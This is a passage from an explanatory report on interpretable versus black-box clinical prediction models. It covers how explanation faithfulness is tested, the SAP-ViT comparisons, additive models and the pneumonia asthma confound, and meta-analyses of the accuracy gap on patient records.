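The sum is exact, but its terms refer to the patch embeddings after the last layer. By then, attention has mixed information from across the image, so the embedding for a patch at the edge of a tumour may carry information from elsewhere. The researchers therefore freeze the finished classifier and train another network to estimate which original patches are associated with each heavily weighted final embedding. They add up these estimates to make a heatmap, which they describe as approximate.

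A separate network computes the tested heatmap after the classifier has been trained. The heatmap is therefore not the exact sum, and it is closer to a post-hoc explanation than the term "self-attributing" suggests.

The researchers compared SAP-ViT's accuracy with that of IA-ViT and of a standard vision transformer configured and trained in the same way as SAP-ViT. IA-ViT is an interpretable design that trains an explaining network alongside the predicting one.

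| Dataset | Images | SAP-ViT accuracy | Standard transformer accuracy | IA-ViT accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain tumour MRI | 7,023 | 0.993 | 0.973 | 0.905 |
| COVID chest X-ray | 21,165 | 0.955 | 0.929 | 0.658 |
| Pneumonia chest X-ray | 5,856 | 0.909 | 0.888 | 0.713 |
| Breast ultrasound | 780 | 0.878 | 0.780 | 0.559 |

SAP-ViT did not lose accuracy on any dataset, but the evidence that it gained accuracy is uneven. On pneumonia, the difference of 0.021 is about the size of the reported uncertainty for each model. The large difference on breast ultrasound comes from the smallest dataset, where the standard transformer's score has an uncertainty of 0.074.

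Zhang and colleagues measured faithfulness by subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score, so a larger difference means a more faithful explanation. They applied LIME, SHAP, Grad-CAM and attention rollout to the standard transformer.

| Explanation | Model explained | Brain MRI | COVID | Pneumonia | Breast ultrasound | Mean gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAP-ViT's heatmap | SAP-ViT | 0.333 | 0.228 | 0.130 | 0.171 | 0.216 |
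| LIME | Standard | 0.138 | 0.121 | 0.248 | 0.066 | 0.143 |
| Attention rollout | Standard | 0.183 | 0.143 | 0.136 | 0.067 | 0.132 |
| Grad-CAM | Standard | 0.117 | 0.055 | 0.187 | 0.163 | 0.131 |
| SHAP | Standard | 0.089 | 0.068 | 0.076 | −0.013 | 0.055 |
| IA-ViT's heatmap | IA-ViT | −0.007 | 0.014 | −0.003 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

They conclude that building attribution into the prediction can make explanations more faithful while keeping the model accurate.

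### Other reasons for SAP-ViT's lead

SAP-ViT's mean gap is 0.073 larger than LIME's, but the two explanations are of different models. Halving the sepsis model's weights reduces the gap for a perfect ranking from 0.22 to 0.12. The two four-input models, each with an exact explanation, have gaps of 0.25 and 0.55. A difference of 0.073 could therefore arise even if the explanations were equally faithful.

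LIME had the better deletion score on all four datasets, so SAP-ViT's lead over LIME came entirely from insertion. On brain MRI, LIME scored 0.380 on deletion, where lower is better, and SAP-ViT scored 0.400. On insertion, where higher is better, LIME scored 0.518 and SAP-ViT scored 0.733. A high insertion score can mean that the heatmap ranked the right patches first, but it can also mean that the model makes a confident prediction from almost any part of the scan.

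Scoring a random ranking on each model would help to separate these possibilities, but the study's results do not include this test. The midpoint between the insertion and deletion scores is a rough substitute, because it equals the average random score for a model that adds up its inputs. On brain MRI, the midpoint is 0.57 for SAP-ViT and about 0.45 for the post-hoc methods. This suggests that SAP-ViT gives higher probabilities to partly blank scans, regardless of the order in which patches are added or removed.

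The lack of a random ranking matters less for the gap between insertion and deletion scores. Because insertion mirrors deletion, a random ranking would give a gap of about zero for any model, as long as the tester fills in removed patches the same way in both tests. SAP-ViT's heatmaps did clearly better than that. But the largest gap possible can still differ greatly between models.

SAP-ViT also did not score highest on every dataset. On pneumonia, it came fourth, behind LIME, Grad-CAM and attention rollout. On breast ultrasound, it led Grad-CAM by 0.008, which is less than the uncertainty of 0.051 in Grad-CAM's score. The researchers suggest that signs of pneumonia are spread over the lungs, which does not suit a model that concentrates on a few patches. To check, they measured how evenly texture was spread across the images in each dataset. Texture was most diffuse in the pneumonia X-rays,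 but it was almost as diffuse in the COVID X-rays, where SAP-ViT scored highest, so their explanation is weak.

IA-ViT's results show that an interpretable design does not guarantee a faithful heatmap. IA-ViT failed partly because it hardly used the breast ultrasound scans, which left little for an explanation to find. Its average recall across the three classes was 34%, about what it would have achieved by giving every scan the same label. But on brain MRI, where it was 90.5% accurate, its gap was still no better than chance.

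SAP-ViT's additive structure did not produce a high mean gap on its own either. When the researchers trained the model without the penalty on spread-out weights, its prediction was still an exact sum over final patches, but its mean gap fell to 0.034, lower than any post-hoc method's. The penalty may have made the heatmaps more faithful. It may also have raised the highest possible score by making the model depend on fewer patches, as in the second four-input model. The published figures are not enough to separate these effects.

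The comparison put SAP-ViT at a disadvantage because deletion tests tend to favour heatmaps made for one diagnosis, as Grad-CAM's are, and SAP-ViT produces the same heatmap whichever diagnosis the doctor asks about. SAP-ViT's heatmaps may well be more faithful than the alternatives, but the comparison cannot establish this because it changed both the model and the explanation.

### Two explanations of the same classifier

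In *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* (August 2026), Formby, Wang and Smith avoided this problem by comparing two explanations of one classifier. One network produces a mask for each image, and the system replaces the parts of the image where the mask is dark with random noise of the same average brightness and contrast. A second network classifies both the masked and the original image. They trained the two networks together.

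The researchers regard the mask as inherently faithful when the prediction comes from the masked image, because the classifier receives nothing else. The classifier does receive only the visible pixels, but the masking network receives the whole image and could in principle learn to encode the answer in the mask's shape. A doctor would then mistake the visible region for the evidence when the prediction depended on its outline.

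For predictions from the original image, faithfulness is an open question, and the researchers tested it against occlusion maps of the same classifier:

| Explanation | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in mask | 57.46% | 16.01% |
| Occlusion | 57.20% | 18.66% |

Differences between models cannot explain these results. The mask was slightly better on deletion and practically equal on insertion, a much smaller advantage than SAP-ViT appeared to have. Occlusion did better over the first 20% of pixels, the ones a doctor would probably look at.

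The insertion test also favored the mask, because the classifier had trained on images in which noise covered the areas the mask ranked lowest, and the test's half-restored images look much the same. Occlusion ranks the pixels differently, so its half-restored images were less like the training images. The test used 500 everyday photographs and no medical images, and it did not include a random ranking.

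Formby and colleagues did measure accuracy on medical images. Their baseline was an ordinary network of the same type as their classifier.

| Dataset | Baseline accuracy | Accuracy on original images | Accuracy on masked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung CT | 71.95% | 71.20% | 71.22% |
| Brain MRI | 88.16% | 87.07% | 86.02% |
| Abdominal and pelvic ultrasound | 95.80% | 95.80% | 95.24% |

Performance therefore fell by at most about two percentage points. On ultrasound, though, the masks were not very informative. The system could hide enough of the image to meet its target by covering the black background, so it often left the whole central part of the scan visible.

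### A score designed for comparing models

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, found a much larger advantage for interpretable designs, using a test built for comparing models. They first trained each network a little further on photographs, half of which had one random patch blanked out, so that missing patches would be familiar. They then divided each test image into 16 patches, deleted them one at a time, and recorded how far the score for the correct class fell. Finally, they calculated the correlation between the ranking of these drops and the explanation's ranking of the patches. The correlation is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for a random ranking. Halving a model's weights would not affect it, because only the order of the drops counts.

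The best general-purpose post-hoc method scored 0.25 for faithfulness on ResNet-50. BagNet-33, which classifies an image by combining evidence from small regions, scored 0.797 with its own explanations. Confidence cannot explain so large a difference. But the test deletes one patch at a time, which suits a model that treats regions separately. BagNet-33 was also less accurate, at 68% against 77% for ResNet-50. B-cos, an interpretable version of ResNet-50, had a smaller lead in faithfulness but was 76% accurate.

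In the same study, Hesse and colleagues applied one set of explanation methods to networks with 18, 50, 101 and 152 layers, and the scores fell as the networks got deeper. A developer could therefore make an interpretable model look better by comparing it with a very deep network.

### A protocol for a fair comparison

These results suggest a procedure for comparing an interpretable model's explanations with a black box's:

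1. Train both models on the same patients, and repeat the training several times, because faithfulness scores can vary between equally accurate versions of a model.
2. Put all the explanations in the same format. SAP-ViT scored square patches, while LIME and SHAP scored irregular regions, so each deletion step could remove a different amount of the image.
3. Use the same removal rule for both models, after training both on partly removed inputs, and check whether a second rule gives the same result.
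4. Score many random rankings on each model, and report how far each explanation exceeds that model's own random score. For small numbers of inputs, find the best and worst possible scores too.
5. Report patients with and without the predicted disease separately, since removing inputs may have little effect on a prediction of "healthy".
6. Run the post-hoc methods on the interpretable model as well as on the black box.

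The last step takes little work because LIME and SHAP can be used on any model, and Parveen and Zia did it with their lung-nodule network. The SAP-ViT study did not, and the most useful number it lacks is LIME's score on SAP-ViT itself. If that score were 0.10, SAP-ViT's heatmap would have beaten LIME on equal terms. If it were 0.25, LIME would have explained SAP-ViT better than the model's own heatmap did, and the lead over the standard transformer would have come from the model.

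A hospital might still prefer SAP-ViT in the second case because it would be easier to explain faithfully. But its doctors should then look at the LIME explanations instead of the built-in ones.

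## Scorecards, trees and additive models: explanations that are the calculation

SAP-ViT's heatmap needed testing because a separate network produced it. Scorecards, short decision trees and additive models have no separate explanation to test. The doctor reads the same numbers the model uses to calculate the risk, so the explanation cannot misdescribe the calculation. The explanation can still mislead the doctor about the disease, as a set of pneumonia models nearly did in the 1990s.

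### Points and branches

A scorecard gives a patient points for certain facts and adds them up. *Interactivity and Transparency in Medical Risk Assessment with Supersparse Linear Integer Models* (2019) describes one that predicts whether doctors will have trouble putting a breathing tube into a patient's airway. Totals run from 0 to 12, and a total of 4 or more indicates that they will. Other scorecards, such as the intensive-care one by Zhu and colleagues, also convert each total into a risk.

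One way to make a scorecard is to fit a logistic regression and round its weights, which can reduce accuracy. The algorithm in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores* (2016) searches directly for the small whole-number weights that predict best. Researchers have used it to predict seizures in intensive care and to screen adults for ADHD.

A decision tree is a series of questions in which each answer determines the next question. In an invented example, the first question is whether a patient's lactate is above 4. If it is, the second is whether the systolic blood pressure is below 90. If 200 patients in the training data met both conditions and 60 of them died, the tree's predicted risk of death for the next such patient is 30%. The explanation for that prediction is the patient's path through the tree, from high lactate to low blood pressure.

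Most software builds a tree greedily, choosing the best question at each point without looking ahead. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) also tested a newer method that searches for the provably best small tree and tends to produce shorter paths.

### Additive models and the explainable boosting machine

An additive model replaces a scorecard's points with curves. Each input has its own curve, and the height of the curve at the patient's value is that input's contribution to the log-odds:

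log-odds = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Here b is a baseline and f₁ is the curve for the first input, x₁. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. Some additive models also include terms for pairs of inputs, such as f₁₂(x₁, x₂), and a doctor can read each of these terms from a coloured grid.

The explainable boosting machine builds these curves from small decision trees. It starts with flat curves and goes through the inputs one at a time, fitting a small tree that uses only that input to predict the remaining errors and adding the result to the input's curve. It repeats this cycle many times. Because each tree uses one input, all the trees for age add up to a single stepped curve. The software can then look for pairs of inputs that together predict some of the remaining error.

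Caruana, Lou and colleagues, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), used a model of this kind to predict death from pneumonia. Its baseline was about −2.2, or a risk of 10%. The age term was −0.27 for patients under 50 and +0.35 at age 86, and a temperature above 41.5 °C added at least 1. In the table, the fever term is set to exactly 1 and the patients' other terms are assumed to cancel out.

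| Term | Patient aged 86 | Patient aged 45 |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | −2.20 | −2.20 |
| Age | +0.35 | −0.27 |
| Temperature above 41.5 °C | +1.00 | +1.00 |
| All other terms | 0 | 0 |
| Log-odds | −0.85 | −1.47 |
| Risk of death | 30% | 19% |

The explanation is exact because the terms add up to the log-odds. Changing the fever term from 1 to 0 would lower the log-odds by exactly 1 for both patients, so a removal test would only confirm what the table already shows. The terms are exact only for the log-odds, however. The same fever term adds 16 percentage points to the older patient's risk and 11 to the younger patient's.

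Additive models are also much more compact than equivalent trees. *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (2025) shows that software can rewrite an additive model with stepped curves as a decision tree that tests each input at most once. But with ten inputs and five steps per curve, the additive model needs only 50 numbers, while the tree could have almost 10 million endpoints.

### Why the models learned that asthma lowers the risk

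In the mid-1990s, a large US project tested whether machine learning could identify pneumonia patients who were safe to treat at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

The project also tested a method that learns readable rules, and one of its rules was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. The pattern was in the data because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than pneumonia patients in general. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have withheld the care that lowered these patients' risk.

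The team assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They could have corrected it, for instance by retraining without the asthma input, but they worried about similar patterns that nobody had noticed, such as one that might have come from unusually aggressive treatment of pregnant women. They therefore chose logistic regression. It had also learned that asthma lowers the risk, but they could see the weight and change it.

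About twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues trained their additive model on 9,847 patients from the same project and tested it on another 4,352. It was slightly more accurate than a random forest, and its asthma term again lowered the predicted risk. So did its terms for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, which the original team had not flagged. The researchers suspect that these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care. A doctor can remove such a term, or redraw the asthma term so that it raises the predicted risk, without retraining the model.

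The curves also revealed problems with the records. The heart-rate curve was flat between 40 and 120 because no patient had a recorded rate in that range. The 91% of patients whose heart rate was normal or missing had a rate of 0 in the data.

### Exact but too long to read

The pneumonia model had 56 terms, 46 for single inputs and 10 for pairs. Caruana and colleagues also built a model with 4,456 terms to predict whether a patient would return to hospital within 30 days. No doctor could study that many graphs, so the researchers displayed the six terms that raised the risk most for each of three patients. The size of everything left out follows from the predicted risks and the average readmission rate of 8.9%:

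| Patient | Predicted risk | Sum of the six displayed terms | Sum of the other 4,450 terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.3% | +1.49 | +3.46 |
| 2 | 92.6% | +1.54 | +3.32 |
| 3 | 8.7% | +0.20 | −0.22 |

For the two high-risk patients, the displayed terms account for less than a third of the rise above the average. For the third patient, all six displayed terms raise the risk, yet the prediction is slightly below average because the terms that lower it are not displayed. The full sum is exact, but showing only a few of its terms can mislead in the same way as an incomplete post-hoc explanation.

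Caruana and colleagues reply that often fewer than 100 terms matter for any one patient. That is far fewer than 4,456, but still a lot to read at a bedside. A display could at least show the sum of the terms it omits, so the doctor can see when they make up most of the prediction.

### Credit that moves between correlated inputs

Four of the six terms displayed for patient 1 were counts of hospital stays: 40 in total, 19 in the past year, 10 in the past six months and 4 in the past three months. Together they added about 1.1 to the log-odds. A stay last month appears in all four counts, so a model that gave more weight to one and less to another might predict almost equally well. The total of 1.1 is therefore probably more reliable than the share assigned to each count.

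*A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2019) mentions an extreme case, a model that includes age in both years and days. As with the formulas for haemoglobin and haematocrit, many different pairs of weights would then produce the same risk for any given patient. Some pairs would give age in years a negative weight, as if getting older were protective, and the explanation would still describe the model exactly.

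The same thing can happen whenever a combination of other curves can reproduce the curve for one input, which statisticians call concurvity. *Curve Your Enthusiasm* (2023) proposes penalizing a model during training if its curves are correlated. This makes the explanation more stable, but the choice of input can still be arbitrary. Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, point out that if two inputs are identical, the penalized model will use one of them, though nothing in the data favours either. In artificial data they generated, three inputs directly affected the outcome. Replacing one of them with a correlated input that had no direct effect raised the average error only from 0.528 to 0.539, an increase about the size of the variation between training runs.

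Correlation also limits what doctors can achieve by editing a model. The pneumonia records include wheezing and chronic lung disease as well as asthma. If the terms for those conditions capture some of the effect of the intensive care that asthma patients received, setting the asthma term to zero won't remove that part.

### Several ways to divide an interaction

Pair terms create another ambiguity, even when the inputs are unrelated. Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, show that a model's builder can move effects between pair terms and single-input terms without changing any prediction. Suppose a score rises by 1 only when a patient has both of two signs. For a patient with both, four versions of the model divide that 1 as follows:

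| Version | Baseline | First sign | Second sign | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| B | 0 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| C | +0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| D | +0.01 | +0.09 | +0.09 | +0.81 |

All four versions also give a score of 0 to patients with one sign or neither. In version B, the pair term is −1 for anyone with at least one sign, so it cancels the contribution of a single sign. A doctor would conclude from version A that the combination is dangerous, and from version B that each sign is dangerous but the combination is partly protective.

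Lengerich and colleagues recommend giving the single-input terms as much of the effect as possible. Their algorithm moves the average of each row and column of a pair's grid into the single-input curves, and repeats this until every average is zero. Versions C and D both follow this rule. They differ because C is calculated with each sign present in half of patients, and D with each sign present in one in ten. The two signs are independent in both cases. The same model can therefore have different explanations at two hospitals with different patients.

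The researchers applied the algorithm to models that predicted death in intensive care. In the additive model designed to put single-input effects first, the age curve hardly changed. The curve for blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function that appeared in many input pairs, changed noticeably. Its shape near a value of 50 depended on which patient population the researchers assumed.

### Equally accurate models with different curves

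The previous examples rearranged a model's terms without changing its predictions, but models can also make somewhat different predictions and be equally accurate overall. Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, trained several kinds of additive model on ten datasets, including records of 24,508 intensive-care patients. One input was the PF ratio, which measures how well the lungs pass oxygen into the blood. In the explainable boosting machine, the risk dropped sharply at a ratio of exactly 332. Doctors had usually not measured the ratio in healthier patients, and whoever prepared the data had filled the gaps with the average, 332.

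A model built from splines, which are smooth curves, could not represent such a narrow drop. Its curve was distorted between 300 and 600, and it underestimated the risk of patients in that range. Yet its AUROC was 0.828, almost the same as the boosting machine's 0.834.

To measure how well each method recovers the true curves, Chang and colleagues kept the real patients' data but replaced the outcomes with ones generated by additive models whose curves they knew. They used five kinds of generating model, because each method is best at recovering curves of its own type, and reported each method's worst result. These are the figures for the pneumonia data:

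| Method | AUROC on the real outcomes | Worst-case recovery of known curves (0 = worst method, 100 = best) |
|---|---|---|
| Fused lasso (flat steps) | 0.853 | 64.4 |
| XGBoost with one input per tree | 0.850 | 60.2 |
| Explainable boosting machine | 0.853 | 40.0 |
| Splines | 0.852 | 3.6 |

The AUROCs are nearly the same, so a hospital that chose a model by accuracy alone could easily end up with the least trustworthy curves.

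Chang and colleagues prefer tree-based models, partly because these models showed dips in risk at systolic blood pressures near 175, 200 and 225. They attribute the dips to doctors treating patients more aggressively above those thresholds. But when they generated outcomes from a smooth blood-pressure curve, the tree-based models still produced a drop at 175 and a jump at 225. So the method itself may have created some of the detail they attribute to treatment.

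The Rashomon set contains every model of a given type whose error on the training data is within a chosen margin of the lowest error. Semenova and colleagues see a large set as an advantage because it is more likely to include a model simple enough to read. A large set is less helpful to a doctor who wants to learn about a disease. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points out that even a perfectly faithful explanation describes just one arbitrary member of the set.

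One response is to report how much each input matters across the whole set, but the result depends on which types of model are in it. In a non-medical example from *CASHomon Sets* (2026), one input had either almost no importance or almost all of it in most of the near-best decision trees. In a broader set that included boosted trees and neural networks, the same input's importance was between 0.25 and 0.6 in most models, on a scale from 0 to 1.

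### Faithful to the model, wrong about the disease

*All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (Li, 2026) tries to make use of this variety. Language models write many explanations of the patterns in a dataset, test each one by using it to make predictions, and revise it after errors. The system then keeps the claims that appear in more than half of the explanations. Li tested it on 28,800 patients who had received blood stem cells from a donor, predicting how many months they would survive without a relapse or other serious event. Increasing the number of explanations from 10 to 50 reduced the typical error only from 19.98 to 19.85 months, and using 200 made no further difference. The study does not report how often the explanations of the transplant data disagreed, so it does not show how large the problem is for these patients.

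Li uses "faithfulness" to mean closeness to the true relationships in the data, whereas most researchers who test explanations use it to mean closeness to the model. The asthma term was faithful in both senses, because the additive model lowered the predicted risk for patients with asthma, and those patients did die less often. A majority vote among models would have kept the claim that asthma lowers risk, because the rule learner, the logistic regression and the additive model all learned the same pattern.

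Li therefore treats causal claims as a separate level that needs its own evidence, and makes no such claims. A doctor deciding whether to send home a pneumonia patient with asthma needs to know how likely the patient is to die without intensive care, which is a causal question. The records contain little information about this, because hospitals rarely withheld that care, and withholding it just to collect the data would usually be unethical.

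## How much accuracy interpretable models lose on patient records

The pneumonia team of the 1990s chose logistic regression even though neural networks had a much higher AUROC (0.86 versus 0.77). Later evidence suggests that gaps this large are unusual on patient records. Christodoulou and colleagues (2019) pooled 145 comparisons between logistic regression and machine learning on tabular clinical data, all with a low risk of bias, and found no benefit from machine learning.

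Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Comparing Machine Learning and Logistic Regression in Clinical Prediction Modelling*, point out that this result covers only AUROC, because 56 of the 71 studies did not report calibration and only one measured whether using the predictions would do patients more good than harm. They also note that more than half of the studies did not clearly report how they tuned their models, and that Christodoulou's team did not examine whether the gap depended on the number of patients, the number of inputs or the tuning. An average gap of zero could therefore hide some datasets where machine learning performed clearly better and others where it performed worse.

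Some models labeled "machine learning" are not black boxes. Hu and colleagues note that many studies use the label for any logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, which is as easy to read as ordinary logistic regression. Ordinary logistic regression is one of the least flexible interpretable models, so the 145 comparisons are weak evidence about additive models.

Hu and colleagues also want researchers to compare stability. If a team repeated its whole procedure on another sample from the same population, the new model might give the same patient a very different risk. The explanation would probably change too, even if each explanation was faithful to its own model. Small samples make this instability worse, and a 2023 review found that 73% of logistic regression models in medicine had fewer patients than the recommended minimum. Black boxes usually need more data. In one study,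 random forests sometimes needed 20 or more times as many events per input as logistic regression to perform stably.

### Measuring the gap

A fair comparison between an interpretable model and a black box needs the same patients, inputs and outcome, and equal effort in tuning both models. Most models have settings that developers choose by trial, such as the number of trees in a random forest or the size of the penalty in a regression. If a team tries hundreds of settings for its black box but uses the default settings for its regression, part of the accuracy gap it finds will come from the unequal tuning.

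Both models should then predict the outcomes of the same held-out patients, and the analysis should be paired. Elizabeth DeLong and colleagues published the standard paired test for AUROC in 1988. It relies on the AUROC being an average over patients. In the earlier five-patient example, the model ranked patient A, who died, above all three survivors, a share of 1. It ranked patient C, who also died, above two of the three, a share of 0.67. The AUROC is the average of these two shares, 0.83.

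The DeLong test calculates this share for every patient with the event, under both models, and subtracts one model's share from the other's. It does the same for patients without the event, using the share of patients with the event whom the model ranks higher. If m patients had the event and n did not:

(standard error of the gap)² = (variance of the m differences) / m + (variance of the n differences) / n

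An accuracy gap between two models is statistically significant at the usual 5% level if it is more than 1.96 times its standard error. The two models often misrank the same patients, so their patient-by-patient differences are small and this test is much more sensitive than comparing two separate confidence intervals.

AUROC does not suit studies that follow patients for different lengths of time. These studies usually report concordance, also called the C-index. It is the share of comparable pairs of patients in which the model gave the higher risk to the one who had the event first. A pair is comparable only if the researchers know who had the event first. Take four invented patients in a study of falls:

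| Patient | Predicted risk | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | fell at 3 months |
| B | 10% | left the study at 5 months without a fall |
| C | 25% | fell at 8 months |
| D | 5% | no fall in 12 months |

Patient A fell before the other three, which gives three comparable pairs, and C fell before D, which gives a fourth. Nobody knows whether B fell before C or D, so those pairs do not count. The model orders every comparable pair correctly except A and C, so its concordance is three out of four, or 0.75. Researchers usually estimate the uncertainty of a gap in concordance by bootstrapping. They draw test patients at random, with repeats allowed, calculate the gap for that draw, and repeat the process perhaps 1,000 times.

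An accuracy gap between models at one hospital may not hold at another. Chen and Huang (2026), in *Machine Learning–Based Prediction of Disease-Free Survival in Breast Cancer*, trained XGBoost to predict how long patients would survive without a relapse after surgery. Its AUROC for five-year outcomes was 0.840 on the training patients, 0.822 on other patients from the same centre, and 0.762 on 304 patients from a separate research collection. They report that XGBoost assigned patients to risk levels better than Cox regression, the standard statistical model for time until an event. But the 95% interval for XGBoost's concordance on the 304 outside patients ran from 0.654 to 0.843, so a gap of 0.01 or 0.02 would probably go undetected in a group that small.

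Few studies test their models on an outside group of patients. Of the studies tabulated in the 2026 review *Machine Learning and Deep Learning Models for Predicting Future Falls*, only one reported such results.

### Additive models against black boxes

Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off*, compared seven kinds of additive model with seven commonly used machine-learning models on 20 benchmark datasets. They searched extensively for good settings and trained models 68,500 times. They conclude that there is no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability on tabular data, so a developer need not assume an interpretable model will be less accurate. There could still be a gap on a particular dataset, and the benchmark was not specifically medical.

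*Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (Doohan, Kook and Burke, 2025), a broader review, supports a similar conclusion. It collected 143 papers that had tried both kinds of model on the same data, covering 430 datasets. The original researchers judged the neural network better on 27% of the datasets, the additive model better on 19%, and the two equivalent on 9%. They gave no clear verdict on the rest.

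Doohan and colleagues also analysed the reported scores. For AUROC, they compared how far each model fell short of a perfect score:

log-ratio = log[(1 − AUROC of additive model) / (1 − AUROC of neural network)]

A positive log-ratio means the neural network had the higher AUROC. AUROCs of 0.80 for the additive model and 0.82 for the network give a log-ratio of 0.11. AUROCs of 0.96 and 0.98 give 0.69, because the same improvement of 0.02 halves the remaining gap to a perfect score of 1. The analysis also allowed for the tendency of results from the same paper to resemble each other.

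No type of model consistently performed best. Neural networks tended to do better on larger datasets and on those with more inputs, but this advantage narrowed over time.

Only 25 of the 430 datasets came from health research, so the review is indirect evidence about medicine. The datasets were typically small, with a median of 1,400 cases and seven inputs. Most of the networks were small too, and 70% of those whose depth was reported had a single hidden layer. The results therefore cannot show how additive models compare with the strongest black boxes of 2026. When a paper had tried several versions of either kind of model, Doohan and colleagues recorded the best one, which favours whichever kind the paper had tuned more.

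Accuracy also depends on which interpretable model is used. Billa and colleagues tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found that the best one is hard to choose in advance. They tested no black box, so their study cannot measure how much accuracy interpretable models lose. On the 137 datasets where the task was to predict a quantity, the explainable boosting machine and a method that searches for short formulas were usually the most accurate. On the 79 datasets with a yes-or-no outcome, the usual task in clinical prediction, the ranking changed from one dataset to the next. Characteristics such as size and class balance did not reliably predict which method would be most accurate.

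A developer who tries only one interpretable model may therefore overestimate the loss of accuracy. However, the study's datasets were tidier than hospital records, because Billa and colleagues deleted inputs and cases with missing values and dropped datasets that would have needed too much deletion.

### Heart attacks and strokes in people with diabetes

In *A Responsible Framework for Assessing, Selecting, and Explaining Machine Learning Models* (2025), Yang, Liao and colleagues trained models to predict which people with type 2 diabetes would have a heart attack or a stroke within five years. They used data on the 9,635 participants with complete records in a trial of 10,251, training the models on 6,745 people and testing them on the other 2,890.

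| Model | AUROC, heart attack | AUROC, stroke |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.716 | 0.716 |
| XGBoost | 0.695 | 0.714 |
| Logistic regression limited to a few inputs | 0.705 | 0.731 |
| Logistic regression with a penalty | 0.704 | 0.700 |
| Optimized decision tree | 0.687 | 0.625 |

For heart attacks, the random forest was 0.011 ahead of the best interpretable model. For strokes, the regression with few inputs was 0.015 ahead of the forest. The researchers conclude that simple models performed about as well as complex ones, which seems right for the regressions. The tree, which they limited to three or four levels of questions to keep it readable, did noticeably worse on strokes.

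These rankings are uncertain. Only 197 people had a stroke, so the test group probably included about 60 of them. By a standard approximation, an AUROC of 0.72 based on so few events has a 95% margin of error of about ±0.07. The results table gives no confidence intervals, and all the figures come from one random split of the data.

The table also contains at least one error. It lists naive Bayes as 42% accurate for heart attacks, but the model correctly identified 56% of the people who had one and 77% of those who did not, and overall accuracy must lie between those two figures. The error does not directly affect the AUROCs, but it is a reason not to rely on small differences between them.

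The best model may also depend on the patient. For heart attacks, the random forest had a higher AUROC than the penalized regression among women (0.760 against 0.702) but a lower one among men (0.673 against 0.689). A single overall figure doesn't show this difference, although both groups are small enough that chance could explain some of it.

### Using a black box to improve a readable model

Yan, Machlanski and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI to Guide the Design of Interpretable Prediction Models*, used a black box to look for patterns that an interpretable model had missed. Their interpretable model was a Cox regression, which multiplies a baseline rate of events by a factor that depends on the patient:

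rate at time t = baseline rate at time t × e^(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ)

The weights are as readable as those of a logistic regression, but the basic model has no curves or interactions. With 100 inputs there are 4,950 possible pairs, too many for researchers to consider by hand, so the team trained a random survival forest (a random forest for time until an event) and explained it with SHAP. They dropped inputs with negligible SHAP scores, added a curve where an input's score did not rise or fall steadily with its value, and added an interaction where one input's scores differed between groups defined by another input.

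Yan and colleagues applied this to 220,341 Scottish patients aged 50 or over, 8,489 of whom had a fall or related injury within a year. The revised Cox model used curves for age, frailty, body mass index and local deprivation, and let the effect of age depend on four other inputs. Its concordance was 0.719 (95% interval 0.708 to 0.731), compared with 0.715 (0.702 to 0.727) for the original model.

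Those two intervals overlap almost completely, and treating them as independent would give an interval for the gain of about −0.013 to 0.021. The paired interval is 0.001 to 0.007, so the improvement is probably real but very small. The revised model was also no harder to read, with 70 parameters instead of 73.

The forest's own score appears in an earlier version of the study, *Explainable AI for Data-Driven Design of High-Dimensional Predictive Studies*. That version covered 245,614 patients with up to five years of follow-up, so its figures can't be compared with the published ones.

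| Model in the earlier version | Concordance | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|
| Original Cox | 0.805 | 1.063 |
| Cox with added interactions | 0.811 | 0.966 |
| Cox with all the suggested changes | 0.815 | 0.950 |
| Random survival forest | 0.820 | 1.142 |

The forest's concordance was 0.015 higher than the original Cox model's, and the suggested changes closed two-thirds of that gap. Adding only the curves gave a concordance of 0.805, so most of the improvement came from interactions. But the model with interactions added 221 of them, far more than a doctor could read. The paired tests compared only the Cox models, so the remaining 0.005 gap to the forest may not be a real difference.

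A calibration slope of 1 is ideal. A slope above 1 means the predicted risks are too close together, and a slope below 1 means they are too spread out. The forest ranked patients best but had the slope furthest from 1. In two smaller datasets, on breast cancer and HIV, it also ranked patients slightly better than the original Cox model but had a worse slope. Developers can often correct the slope afterwards, but a hospital that used the forest's risks unchanged would have had better rankings and less accurate percentages.

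In the breast cancer data, the revised Cox model overtook the forest, with a concordance of 0.687 against 0.673. This is weak evidence because the test group had only about 137 patients. The study gives the interval for the revised model as 0.687 to 0.687, which cannot be right for so few people.

Using SHAP this way avoids some of the problems with unfaithful explanations. If the SHAP scores describe the forest inaccurately and the researchers add a useless interaction as a result, they can find out by testing the revised Cox model on held-out patients. The doctor then reads the Cox model's weights and doesn't have to rely on the SHAP scores.

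### Tabular foundation models as a stronger baseline

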